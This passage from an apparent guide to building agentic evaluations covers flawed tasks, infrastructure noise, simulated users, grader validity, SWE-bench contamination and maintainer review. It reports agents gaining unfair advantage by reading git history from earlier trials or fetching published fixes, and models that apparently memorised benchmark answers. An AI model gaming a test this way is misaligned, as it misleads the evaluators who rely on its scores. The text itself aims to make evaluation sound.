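The do-nothing agent does so well because many of the airline tasks contain requests that a good agent should refuse. Such tasks are still worth including. Anthropic warns that if a team tests only whether an agent searches the web when it should, it may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything. Its own tests of web search in the Claude app included questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, has criteria that require the agent to avoid a harmful or prohibited step. An agent that violates one of these criteria fails the task, even if the rest of its work is correct.

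An agent that does nothing will pass any task that only checks whether it avoided prohibited steps. Task writers can require evidence of understanding, such as a correct explanation of why an airline can't change a ticket. They can also pair each forbidden request with a similar one that the agent should carry out, and report the two pass rates separately. The do-nothing agent would then score 100% on the forbidden requests and 0% on the permitted ones.

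### When no trial passes

Anthropic advises that if a frontier model fails a task in all of 100 trials, the task is probably broken. Some arithmetic shows why. An agent with only a 3% chance of passing each trial would still pass at least once in 100 trials about 95% of the time:

$$1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 0.95$$

Zero passes therefore suggest that the agent's chance of passing is below about 3%. If the agent does reasonably well on the other tasks, few sound tasks should be that hard for it. But a wrong answer key would cause a correct agent to fail every time.

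The inference is weaker with fewer trials, because an agent with a 20% chance of success fails three trials in a row about half the time. It is also weaker on a very hard benchmark. The best model on the first release of Terminal-Bench-Science passed 30% of the time, so an agent may fail every trial on many of the tasks because they are difficult.

Running the reference solution helps separate the two explanations. If it fails, either the task or the solution is broken. If it passes, the task is possible, and the evaluator should check whether the instruction omits something the grader requires.

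### One build: fitting graphene spectra

In *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, a guide Hugging Face published in November 2026, Ghosh, Burtenshaw and Solaiman (2026) describe building a small evaluation. They recommend starting from existing tasks and tools, so that the builders can spend their effort on domain expertise and validation. They adapted a Terminal-Bench task to a scenario in which a physics laboratory wants an agent to analyse Raman spectra of graphene.

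Graphene is a sheet of carbon one atom thick. A Raman spectrum records how a sample shifts the wavelength of laser light, and graphene's spectrum has several peaks. The ratio between two of them indicates how many defects the sheet has. To measure the peaks properly, a researcher fits a curve to each one, which gives its position, width and height.

In *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드*, a Korean summary of Hugging Face's guide, Park (2026) describes tasks with the same parts as those in Terminal-Bench. The test script grades the results the agent saves, and Harbor runs the trials with Terminus-2 as the scaffold. The set contains eight synthetic spectra, which are convenient because whoever generates a spectrum knows the true values of its peaks.

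The guide recommends testing the evaluation before running any model on it. One control submission was a script that read the height of each peak directly from the data instead of fitting curves. It got the expected defect ratio in all eight tasks, so a grader that checked only the ratio would have given it full marks. Ghosh and colleagues added checks on the fitted values of each peak, which the script doesn't produce.

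Whether the shortcut is cheating depends on what the evaluation is meant to show. A laboratory that needs only the ratio might be happy with a script that gets it right eight times out of eight, but this evaluation is supposed to show that an agent can fit peaks, so here the script's result is a false pass. The result also suggests that the synthetic spectra were fairly clean, since noise or overlapping peaks would make heights read from the raw data less reliable. Adding messier spectra would therefore be another way to prevent the shortcut from working, and would probably make the test more like laboratory work.

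The team ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b three times on each of eight tasks, and it passed 11 of the 24 trials, or 46%. The transcripts showed that in 11 of the 13 failures it left no result file, and in the other two the fit was wrong. Among the 13 trials that produced a file, it therefore passed 85%. That figure may overstate the model's ability, because it could have finished the easier spectra more often. Even so, a laboratory that saw only the 46% might conclude that the model is bad at fitting peaks, when its more common problem was that it didn't deliver any results.

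Eight spectra are enough to find faults in an evaluation but too few to rank the six models the team compared. Hugging Face published the tasks and the records of the runs. When an evaluator must keep test questions secret, Ghosh and colleagues suggest publishing at least the harness, the grading method and the reasons for the task design, so that outsiders can still review them.

### Who should write tasks, and how hard they should be

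Steunebrink argues that tasks should have real business or industrial value and that experts in the field should write or at least specify them. Terminal-Bench-Science takes this approach in research, with 70 tasks drawn from scientists' own work. The argument for using experts is that they know which mistakes matter. For example, a programmer could easily test only the defect ratio, without realising that a physicist also needs the fitted peaks.

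The expert can contribute a task without writing the code. Anthropic encourages product managers, salespeople and staff who work with customers to contribute tasks with the help of a coding agent, because they are close to the users and know what users consider success. An engineer can then check the environment and the grader.

Steunebrink also wants tasks to lie in a "frontier difficulty band", which presumably means that the best agents pass them sometimes but not always. A task that every agent passes, or that every agent fails, can't be used to tell agents apart. But a benchmark team that keeps only the tasks a strong agent fails will also collect broken ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 draft tasks are broken, and that the agent fails all 50 along with 190 (20%) of the other 950. If the team keeps only these 240 tasks, the share of broken tasks rises from 5% to 21%.

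In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, the developers check low-scoring tasks for flaws and tighten tasks that are too easy. Tightening easy tasks suits a benchmark meant to compare leading agents. It would be a mistake for a company that wants to know how often an agent will satisfy its customers, because many real requests are easy and the test should include them in proportion.

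Requiring tasks to have business value has a similar limit, because a safety team may care most about tasks that no honest customer would request, such as the attacks in CVE-Bench.

Tasks can also seem realistic to an expert and still not reflect how people use agents. Writers who follow the checklist tend to produce clear, complete and self-contained instructions, but real users leave things out, refer to files the agent hasn't seen and change their minds halfway through. An agent that does well on carefully specified tasks may be poor at working out what such a user wants. A benchmark can test that ability too, but the writer then has to decide what a good agent should ask and give the simulated user the answers, as τ-bench does with its hidden instructions.

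*Trace2Eval* (2026) instead recovers coding tasks from records of real use. This makes the requests more realistic, but experts still decided which qualities to grade and how much each should count. The records may also contain few examples of work that agents have only recently become able to do, because people tend to ask an agent for things they expect it to manage. Expert-written tasks can fill that gap, while new failures reported by users can show a team which ordinary requests its experts overlooked.

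## Building the environment the agent works in

An agent's score is unreliable if the environment changes from one trial to the next, even if the instruction is clear and the answer key is correct. To compare two agents, or one agent before and after an update, an evaluator needs the same software, files, data and computing resources each time.

### Starting every trial from the same state

Harnesses for coding and command-line tasks usually run each trial in a container. A container starts from an *image*, a stored file system that holds the operating system's tools, the programming languages and the task's files. An image has a name such as "python:3.12", but its publisher can later change the contents and keep the name. Careful evaluators therefore request an image by its *content hash*, a long number calculated from the contents. If any file in the image changes, the hash changes too,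 so the harness either gets the exact image that the task's author tested or stops with an error.

A fixed image doesn't control what the agent downloads during the trial. An agent that installs a data-analysis package in December may get a newer version than one that installed it in June. Evaluators can prevent this by putting packages in the image or by running a local server that offers one version of each. Either way, the agent is limited to the packages the evaluators thought to include.

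Some tasks also need a fixed date. τ-bench's airline lets customers cancel any booking within 24 hours of making it, so the right response to a cancellation request depends on the current time. The airline's policy document gives the agent a fixed time one afternoon in May 2024, and the bookings in the database fit that date. If the agent went by the computer's real clock, every flight would be in the past.

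When a trial ends, the harness deletes the container and everything the agent wrote in it, and the next trial starts from the image again. Trials that run at the same time each get their own container and their own copy of any database. But deleting a container resets only what was inside it. An account on an outside website keeps its history, and if a search service allows 1,000 queries a day, queries from every trial count toward that limit.

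### What happens when trials share state

State shared between trials can raise or lower a score. Anthropic warns that leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources can make several trials fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent. Suppose a harness runs 100 trials, ten on each of ten machines, and the disk on one machine fills up. The ten trials on that machine fail, and that one fault can lower the score by ten points. A calculation that treats the ten failures as independent will understate the uncertainty in the score.

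Such failures also complicate the advice to suspect a broken task when an agent fails all of 100 trials. The container may have too little memory even though the task's instruction and answer key are fine. Running the reference solution in the same container may not reveal this, because its author may have written a program that uses unusually little memory.

Scores can rise when an agent sees what earlier trials left behind. In some internal evaluations, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the git history from previous trials. If a harness restores the files but keeps this history, the next agent can read earlier attempts, including successful ones. The fault is hard to notice from the scores alone because the agent seems to improve with each trial.

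### Measuring infrastructure noise

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) began when the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the computing cluster, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

The cause was how the cluster enforced memory limits. Software that runs containers has two settings: the amount of memory it reserves for a container and the amount at which it shuts the container down. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount for each task, and Anthropic's cluster used that number for both settings, so it shut down any container that went over the recommendation, even for a moment. The service behind the official leaderboard let containers exceed it temporarily.

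Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no cap at all, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. It gave figures for three of them:

| Limit on resources | Infrastructure error rate | Score compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | no significant change |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

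Raising the limit to three times the recommendation prevented most of the crashes but barely affected the score, because most of the agents that crashed were not on the way to a correct solution. Beyond that point, the extra resources helped agents solve tasks. Removing the limit entirely cut errors by a further 1.6 points and raised the score by almost 4. The drop in errors would explain less than half of that gain even if every trial saved from a crash had passed.

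A memory limit can favour some AI models over others. In one task, which involves fitting a Bayesian network (a type of statistical model), some AI models began by installing a large set of standard data-analysis packages. Under a tight limit, the container ran out of memory before they had written any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in tools, which needs far less memory. A tight limit favours the second approach, although many programmers would consider the first more sensible.

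The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 of them ten times each, and giving them five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points. It found the same main effect with several Claude models but didn't rigorously test other companies' models. It also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the service that runs the model slows down when traffic is heavy, but it didn't measure this.

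Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both settings for each task, with a gap between them wide enough to absorb brief spikes in resource use but too narrow to raise scores noticeably. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ceiling of three times the recommended resources met that condition. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the entrants' configurations are known to match. That threshold suits results averaged over many trials. In a single pass through Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, an agent that scores about 50% has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way by the usual formula, so sampling error would be a bigger concern than hardware.

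An evaluator also has to decide how to count a trial that crashes. If 50 of 100 trials pass and 6 crash, the score is 50% with the crashes counted as failures and 53% with them left out. Leaving them out is reasonable after a power cut, but harder to justify when the agent crashed the container by using too much memory, since that removes trials the agent would mostly have failed. Publishing the number of crashes and their causes lets readers calculate the score both ways.

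Network access can also change a score. Cursor, a coding tool company, restricted internet access and sealed the git history on the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Agents had been retrieving published fixes instead of working them out. However, restricting the network may also block documentation that a programmer would legitimately look up.

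### Live websites and frozen copies

An agent that books hotels or compares prices will have to work on real websites, with their advertisements, cookie notices, slow pages and checks for automated visitors, so Online Mind2Web tests agents on live sites. WebArena instead runs its own copies of sites such as a shop and a forum, which stay the same until someone changes them.

Owning the copy also makes it easier to test tasks that change data. On a copied shop, the agent can place an order, the grader can look for it in the shop's database, and the harness can delete it before the next trial. On a real shop, the order would cost money and the evaluator couldn't see the database, so evaluators tend to favour live tests in which the agent only looks things up. Graders for these tests have to rely on what appears on the screen or in the agent's answer.

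Live sites can also change between two agents' runs. Such changes broke some of OSWorld's tasks, and a reader who saw only the lower scores could have blamed the agents. Answers go out of date too. For example, a question about a company's latest revenue has a new answer every quarter. Anthropic lists shifting reference content among the main difficulties of testing research agents.

Frozen copies of websites become outdated. A copy from 2023 still has that year's layouts and software, and developers have had years to tune agents to it. An agent may score 90% on the copy and do much worse on a live site that uses CAPTCHAs.

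Frozen copies of websites are the better choice for a leaderboard that compares agents tested months apart, because nothing else keeps the test the same. A company about to release a web agent has more reason to use live sites. It can limit the effect of site changes on its results by alternating between the old and new versions of its agent during the same hours, so that any change affects both about equally. A person or a script can also check shortly before the run that each task is still possible. Anthropic suggests running shared coding benchmarks at several times and on several days to average out noise. This should also help with slow websites, but not with tasks that a redesign has broken.

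### Simulated users

In a conversation, the user is part of the environment. A fixed script for the user doesn't work well because the evaluator can't predict what an agent will ask or when, so τ-bench and similar harnesses use a language model to play the customer.

Trials are less repeatable when a model plays the customer. In one trial the customer may mention a gift card in the opening message, and in another only when the agent asks about payment. Both fit the customer's instruction, but the second conversation is longer and gives the agent more chances to go wrong. The simulated customer can also make mistakes, as τ-bench's transcripts show.

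Suppose that the customer's mistakes spoil 5% of trials and that the agent never makes any. The agent's average score is 95%, which looks like a small loss. But the chance that it passes eight trials in a row is only

$$0.95^8 \approx 0.66.$$

A reader of that pass^8 figure would conclude that the agent is inconsistent, when all the inconsistency came from the customer. An evaluator can't separate the two by replaying a recorded customer against a new agent, because the recorded replies answer questions that the new agent may not ask. Running the same agent with two different customer models gives a rough idea of how much the customer affects the score. If the score changes by ten points, a five-point difference between agents tested with different customers is weak evidence that one agent is better.

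The customer model therefore needs to stay fixed, which can be difficult. A company can update or withdraw a model that it offers only as an online service, forcing the benchmark's maintainers to use a different one. A model with downloadable weights avoids this problem because the evaluator can store the weights and identify them by content hash.

Giving the simulated customer tools can make it more reliable. In τ²-Bench's telecom tasks, the model playing the customer has to check a simulated phone to find out whether airplane mode is on, so it has less to invent. Tools can provide facts about a device, but they can't show how annoyed a real customer would be by repeated questions. Simulated customers are probably also more patient and articulate than real ones, unless instructed otherwise.

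### How Inspect, Harbor and hosted runs divide the work

As Altunyan (2026), in *Sandboxed agent evals with Harbor*, explains, Harbor builds a separate container for each task and runs the agent in it. Once the agent stops, the grader inspects the container, and Harbor writes the results to a folder on the machine that ran the job. Altunyan points out that each folder covers a single run, so comparing this week's results with last week's takes extra record-keeping. (Altunyan's article appeared on the blog of Braintrust, a company that sells tools for tracking evaluation results.)

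Harbor doesn't have to supply the computer or the scaffold. In the graphene evaluation, Harbor started the trials and collected the results, but the containers ran on Hugging Face's sandbox service. A team can therefore replace one part and keep the rest, as long as it treats the results as coming from a new set-up.

In Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the sandbox is optional, and each test that uses one gets its own. AISI's catalogue of ready-made evaluations marks those that need a sandbox, including some that don't involve an agent. In APPS, for example, the model only has to write code for 5,000 programming problems, but the grader needs somewhere safe to run it. The catalogue also offers Harbor tasks through an adapter. In one set, AlgoTune, an agent has to write programs that run faster than existing ones. In tasks like these, another trial on the same processor could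 slow the program down and directly affect the grade.

Hugging Face's hosted runs move all of this to rented computers. In November 2026, Rogge described testing six open models on Google's *Physical-Engineering's Last Exam*, a benchmark in which each task is a container holding a whole project, sometimes with several applications running inside it. Grading may need another container and a language model. Such a run usually takes a workstation, several paid accounts and a laptop left on for a day, but Rogge's ran entirely on Hugging Face's infrastructure, which also stored the transcripts. The scaffolds weren't designed for this benchmark, so a low score could partly reflect a poor connection between the two. Because everything depends on one provider, a single outage can also affect every model in the comparison.

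Hosted runs are easier to repeat if the plan is exact. *harbor-hf*, a companion tool for Harbor, turns a description of an experiment into a full list of trials before anything runs. It derives each run and trial's identifier from its contents, and gives the whole experiment a hash. Two teams with the same hash have planned the same experiment, though their machines may have behaved differently.

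To repeat an agent evaluation, other teams need the task, the environment, the tools, the record of actions, the final state and the grading code, according to Park in *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드*, whereas a score on a list of questions can be checked from the questions, answers, responses and scoring rule. Few scores of any kind are reported by more than one source. In *Evaluation Cards*, a study Park cites, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one source.

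### A setup error in a cyber range

A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network that testers use to see whether a model can break in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from the institute's hardest range so far, which imitates the network of a fictional research company. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find.

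AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards turned off. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault ended the twelfth. Longer trials are more likely to encounter such faults. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). If a fault occurred once every 500 hours on average, faults would spoil about 8% of 42.6-hour trials and 3% of 15.4-hour trials.

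AISI also disclosed that a misconfiguration gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The models had no login details, but they were in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold inside the network.

The models did take control of the systems, so the passes show that they can get from a foothold to control of a hardened network without human help. The passes don't show that the models could have gained the foothold from outside. Twenty-three successes in a row can't show that they could, because the same error was present every time, and re-grading the transcripts can't show it either. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

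The error matters less when comparing models. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, its failures are, if anything, stronger evidence of a gap in ability. However, AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a better scaffold or a larger budget could improve them. That is true of the network as it ran, but may not be true of the network as AISI designed it, because the models could skip a stage that might have stopped them. This also affects AISI's conclusion that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the models' cyber abilities. One criterion for that rating is an end-to-end attack on a hardened target, and whether these runs were end-to-end depends on whether an attack has to begin outside the network. Many real attackers start with some access, so a foothold is a realistic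 starting point, but AISI designed the test around a different one.

Other differences between the range and a real company came from choices and technical limits. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI turned off one of Windows' security features because it worked badly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and no security team was watching for intruders. The range had no cloud services or real users, so an attacker had fewer ways in but also less to navigate.

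The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the range's security design, but a design review can't find mistakes made later, while building the range. Environments therefore need an equivalent of control submissions. Before the first trial, a script can run from the agent's starting point and try to reach every system the design puts out of bounds. If any attempt succeeds, the evaluator can fix the environment before spending money on trials, or at least change the claim.

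## Answer keys and programmed checks

A grader has outcome validity if its verdict matches what the agent achieved. Without it, even a sound task in a stable environment gives a misleading score. Evaluators like programmed checks because, as Anthropic notes, they are fast, cheap, reproducible and easy to debug. But a program checks only what its author specified, so it can pass wrong work if the author left out something that matters, or fail correct work if the author required something that doesn't.

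### Matching text and numbers

The simplest answer key is a reference answer. Suppose an agent has to find out which city a shop's best customer lives in, and the key is "New York". A check that requires the whole reply to match the key would reject both "New York City" and "The customer lives in New York". Zhu and colleagues recommend that such a check accept equivalent expressions and ignore extra words. The instruction can instead specify a format, and Zhu and colleagues then count a reply in the wrong format as a real failure.

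Searching for the key inside the reply allows for extra words, but it makes false passes more likely. If the key is "New York", the reply "The customer does not live in New York" contains it, and so does a reply that lists every large American city. An agent can also guess a short key such as "yes". Zhu and colleagues found that faults in string matching inflated agents' performance on WebArena by 5.2%. τ-bench also searches for text, but some of its keys are exact dollar amounts, which an agent is unlikely to produce by luck.

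Numbers need a tolerance. If the key is $x^*$ and the agent reports $x$, the check should pass the answer when

$$|x - x^*| \le \varepsilon$$

for some small $\varepsilon$. CORE-Bench's grader was too strict about this. Anthropic found that it failed an agent for answering 96.12 when the key was 96.124991 and further digits. A tolerance of 0.01 would have accepted the rounded answer. The right tolerance depends on the question, though. If a paper reports 96.12% accuracy for a new method and 95.90% for an old one, a tolerance of one point would accept the old method's result as well. If the code gives a slightly different result on every run, the author can run the reference solution several times and accept the range it produces.

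Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. Its score rose to 95% after Anthropic dealt with the rigid matching, ambiguous instructions and irreproducible tasks, and also switched to a less restrictive scaffold, so the 53-point gain can't all be attributed to the grader. A reader could not have known from the first score alone that it was wrong, because 42% is believable on a hard benchmark.

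### Comparing databases and files

When the agent's job is to change something, the harness can inspect the thing it was supposed to change. Take the τ-bench customer with a basic economy ticket, who agrees to cancel it and book another flight. The answer key stores the cancellation and the booking as tool calls, with every argument filled in. When the trial ends, the harness grades the database in five steps:

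1. It computes a hash of the agent's database.
2. It loads a clean copy of the database as it stood before the trial.
3. It runs the tool calls from the answer key on the clean copy, using the same tools the agent had.
4. It computes a hash of that copy.
5. It compares the two hashes. If they match, the agent passes this part of the grade.

The agent can look up any number of flights and ask its questions in any order, because none of that changes the database. The hashes differ if it books an extra bag or cancels another customer's reservation, since the hash covers every record. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking what should have stayed the same as well as what should have changed.

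The method works only if the tools are predictable. If the booking tool gave each reservation a random number, or stamped it with the computer's real time, two correct databases would never match. Because the actions are replayed instead of the finished database being stored, the replay automatically uses the new fare if the maintainers correct one in the starting data. A mismatch between hashes doesn't show which record is wrong, so a developer investigating a failure has to compare the two databases record by record.

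When the agent should refuse a request, the answer key contains no changes, so the expected final database is identical to the starting one. A do-nothing agent therefore passed such tasks in τ-bench with empty responses. Comparing databases can't detect a correct refusal, which happens in the conversation.

A false fail can occur when a task has more than one acceptable outcome. Zhu and colleagues say the key should include every state a successful agent could reach, but task writers don't always foresee them all. On a τ²-Bench task about booking a flight, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and used it to help the customer. The grader marked the trial as a fail, although Anthropic considers the result better for the user than the expected one.

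The airline might not agree. It wrote the policy, the agent works for it, and it might prefer to close the loophole. So whether this was a false fail depends on whose interests the agent should put first, which the task's author has to decide. If the customer comes first, the maintainers can add the second ending to the key and re-grade the old trials. If the airline comes first, they have to reword the policy and run new trials, because the rewording changes what agents read.

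Files are harder to compare than databases because two correct files are seldom identical. A spreadsheet may record when someone saved it, and two programs may save the same table differently. Graders therefore open the file and check selected contents. OSWorld's scripts, for example, inspect files, application settings, database contents and the properties of buttons and other items on the screen. But the selection may again leave out something that matters. Suppose an agent has to repair a formula that adds up a column. A script that reads only the total would pass an agent that typed the right number over the broken formula, and the total would be wrong again as soon as someone changed an entry. The script could catch this by changing an entry and checking that the total updates correctly.

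### Test suites

Graders for code can do the same thing on a larger scale by running the program on chosen inputs. In SWE-bench, the agent submits a *patch*, a set of changes to the project's code. Each task has two lists of tests. Tests on the first list fail on the original code and must pass with the patch, which shows that the patch fixed the problem. Tests on the second list passed before the patch and must still pass, which helps catch patches that fix one feature but break others.

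A test suite covers only some of what a program might have to do. In one SWE-bench task, a curve-fitting function in Seaborn, a charting library, must handle missing data in its inputs, x and y. The project's own test used data with gaps in both. An IBM agent wrote a function that removed the gaps from x and y separately and stopped with an error if the remaining lists had different lengths. That patch passed the test but fails whenever only one input has a gap.

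Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, looked for such cases systematically. They had GPT-4o write additional tests for tasks in SWE-bench Verified and in SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 simpler tasks. They ran the new tests on the human fix and on the agents' patches that had passed the original tests. When a patch behaved differently from the human fix, two of the researchers checked by hand whether the original tests were insufficient. They found 36 tasks with insufficient tests, 26 of them in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those 26 tasks, and 92 were wrong.

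The harness also misread some test results. It extracts the name and result of each test from a printed log, but some names run over two lines. In one Django task, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Such errors affected the test lists of 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Most did no visible harm, but when Yu and colleagues repaired the software, they found that 79 wrong patches in that set had passed.

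Altogether, they found 345 wrong patches that the two benchmarks had passed, 176 in Lite and 169 in Verified. Correcting these results changed the rank of 18 of the 44 agents on the December 2024 Lite leaderboard and 11 of the 45 on the Verified one. At the top of Verified, Amazon's agent had led devlo's by 55.0% to 54.2%, but after the correction both had 53.6%.

The scores changed less than the rankings suggest. The top ten agents on Verified each lost between 0.6 and 1.4 percentage points, so most of the agents that swapped places were nearly tied. Incomplete tests therefore had little effect on the overall picture of what agents could do in 2024, though they could determine which agent ranked first. The true number of wrong patches is probably higher, because the method works only for tasks that at least one agent had passed, and GPT-4o will have missed some of the tests that were needed.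 Generating the extra tests cost an average of $1.60 per task, which is cheap compared with having engineers write them.

Another way to widen coverage is *fuzz testing*, in which the grader automatically generates many inputs and compares the agent's program with a correct one. The inputs must be able to reveal mistakes. Zhu and colleagues give the example of ReLU, a function common in neural networks that turns every negative number into zero. If all the random inputs are negative, a program that always returns zero passes. Poor fuzz-test coverage inflated scores on KernelBench by 31 percentage points, far more than thin tests did on SWE-bench Verified.

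### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified began as an attempt to fix the opposite error. The original SWE-bench had tests that rejected correct patches, vague problem descriptions, and tests that could fail because of the operating system or Python version. In 2024, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team recruited 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of its problems. Three developers independently reviewed each problem, and 500 problems were included in SWE-bench Verified.

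The result was well regarded for some time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, earlier estimated that 5–10% of the tasks had errors. Its page *SWE-bench Verified* cites that estimate and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best published score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or by the benchmark, so it examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts each. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team re-checked any problem they reported.

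The audit, published in February 2026, found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they require one particular way of writing the solution | 35.5% |
| Tests too wide: they check for behaviour the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

A task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has a narrow test. The description asks for diagrams that show the types of a program's variables. The test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the human programmer chose and the description never mentions. An agent that solves the problem but uses a different function name fails before the first test runs. A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, has a test that is too wide. The human fix dealt with three separate problems in one function, and the tests cover all three, but the agent gets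 a description of only one.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks. The auditors chose tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so faults should be much more common among them than in the whole benchmark. They found 82 faulty tasks, about 16% of the 500. The 362 tasks outside the audit may have thin tests, but those tests can't be rejecting every correct solution, since o3 passed them consistently. If the 82 faulty tasks really were impossible, a perfect agent without inside knowledge would score about 84%. The best agents had already reached 81%, so the benchmark could measure little further improvement.

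Three reviewers per task still missed a lot in 2024, probably in part because it's hard to see that a test is too narrow just by reading it. The reader has to imagine a correct solution that the test would reject. By 2026, OpenAI could start from the tasks that a capable model kept failing.

#### Evidence that models had seen the answers

OpenAI's second reason for giving up the benchmark was contamination, meaning that models had been trained on the problems or their solutions. The projects in SWE-bench are public, and AI developers use public code as training data. OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them, from Django, has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter with that name around version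 4.1.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the task description, the human fix and the tests, and could change its approach after each reply. A separate model judged how much the answers revealed, and another checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't leaked the information. All three questioned models reproduced details of at least some tasks.

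Some of the published examples are stronger evidence than others. GPT-5.2, given part of a description saying that Django shouldn't query its database "when username is None", produced the line of code that fixed it. The hint nearly states the fix, so a good programmer might have come close without having seen it. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a programmer's comment from a file in the astronomy library Astropy, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact line numbers of a change, both of which are very hard to guess. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 tasks showed strong contamination, so its evidence shows that the problem exists in models from three companies but not how much it raised their scores.

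Contamination distorts scores most when the tests are faulty. If a test requires a function name that the task description doesn't mention, an agent that solves the problem by reasoning will usually fail, while one that remembers the human fix will pass. OpenAI concluded that further gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same.

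#### The replacement

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI. OpenAI's contamination test had found fewer and milder cases in it. The benchmark's public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. But the recommendation lasted only until July, when OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* attributes this to the tasks' origin in real software projects, which made them too strict, too vague or misleading as tests.

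Ganhotra (2026) reports in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that the top score on the public set had meanwhile climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every broken task had rejected correct work, an agent with no inside knowledge couldn't have scored much above 70%. So either agents could pass many of the broken tasks anyway, or they had access to the answers.

Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard come with an audit trail. The trail would record what reviewers checked and removed, which unstated details the tests require, and what the developers did about leaks. It would also include a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark. OpenAI's audits fall short of that standard because the company didn't publish which tasks it considered broken. Other evaluators therefore can't drop those tasks and recalculate old scores, which would have been the easiest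 way to use the audits. Since the tasks are already public, a list of the faulty ones would have revealed little.

### Whether passing code is good code

Even if the tests were perfect and no model had seen the answers, a project's maintainers might not want a patch that passes. They also care whether others can read the code, whether it follows the project's conventions and whether it will cause trouble later.

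METR (2026) measured this gap by asking four active *maintainers*, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 patches by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers came from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They decided whether they would merge each patch (add it to the project) or ask for changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

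Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%. Merge rates were on average 24 points below the models' test scores after this adjustment, and 35 points below without it. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

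The maintainers rejected patches for different reasons, and only some of those reasons point to errors by the grader. Some patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, so they are false passes by SWE-bench's own standard. Others worked but were badly written. SWE-bench was never presented as a test of style, so passing these patches wasn't a grading error, but a reader would be wrong to take a 60% score to mean that an agent could handle 60% of a project's problems unaided. The mix of reasons also differed between models. GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models, which a score based on tests alone doesn't show.

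METR's set-up put the agents at a disadvantage by giving them a single attempt and no chance to respond to comments, which human contributors usually get. But it was also lenient, because the maintainers ignored the lack of new tests in most patches. METR doesn't claim that agents can't write mergeable code, and it thinks better prompting might solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different for the models of late 2026.

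METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 such patches, covering 27 tasks, and they found a wrongly rejected patch for only one task. This result and OpenAI's finding that most of the hard tasks had faulty tests can both be true, because OpenAI's reviewers judged the tests while METR's judged particular patches. A test can be capable of rejecting good work even if most of the patches it has rejected so far were bad.

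#### Grading on the maintainers' standard

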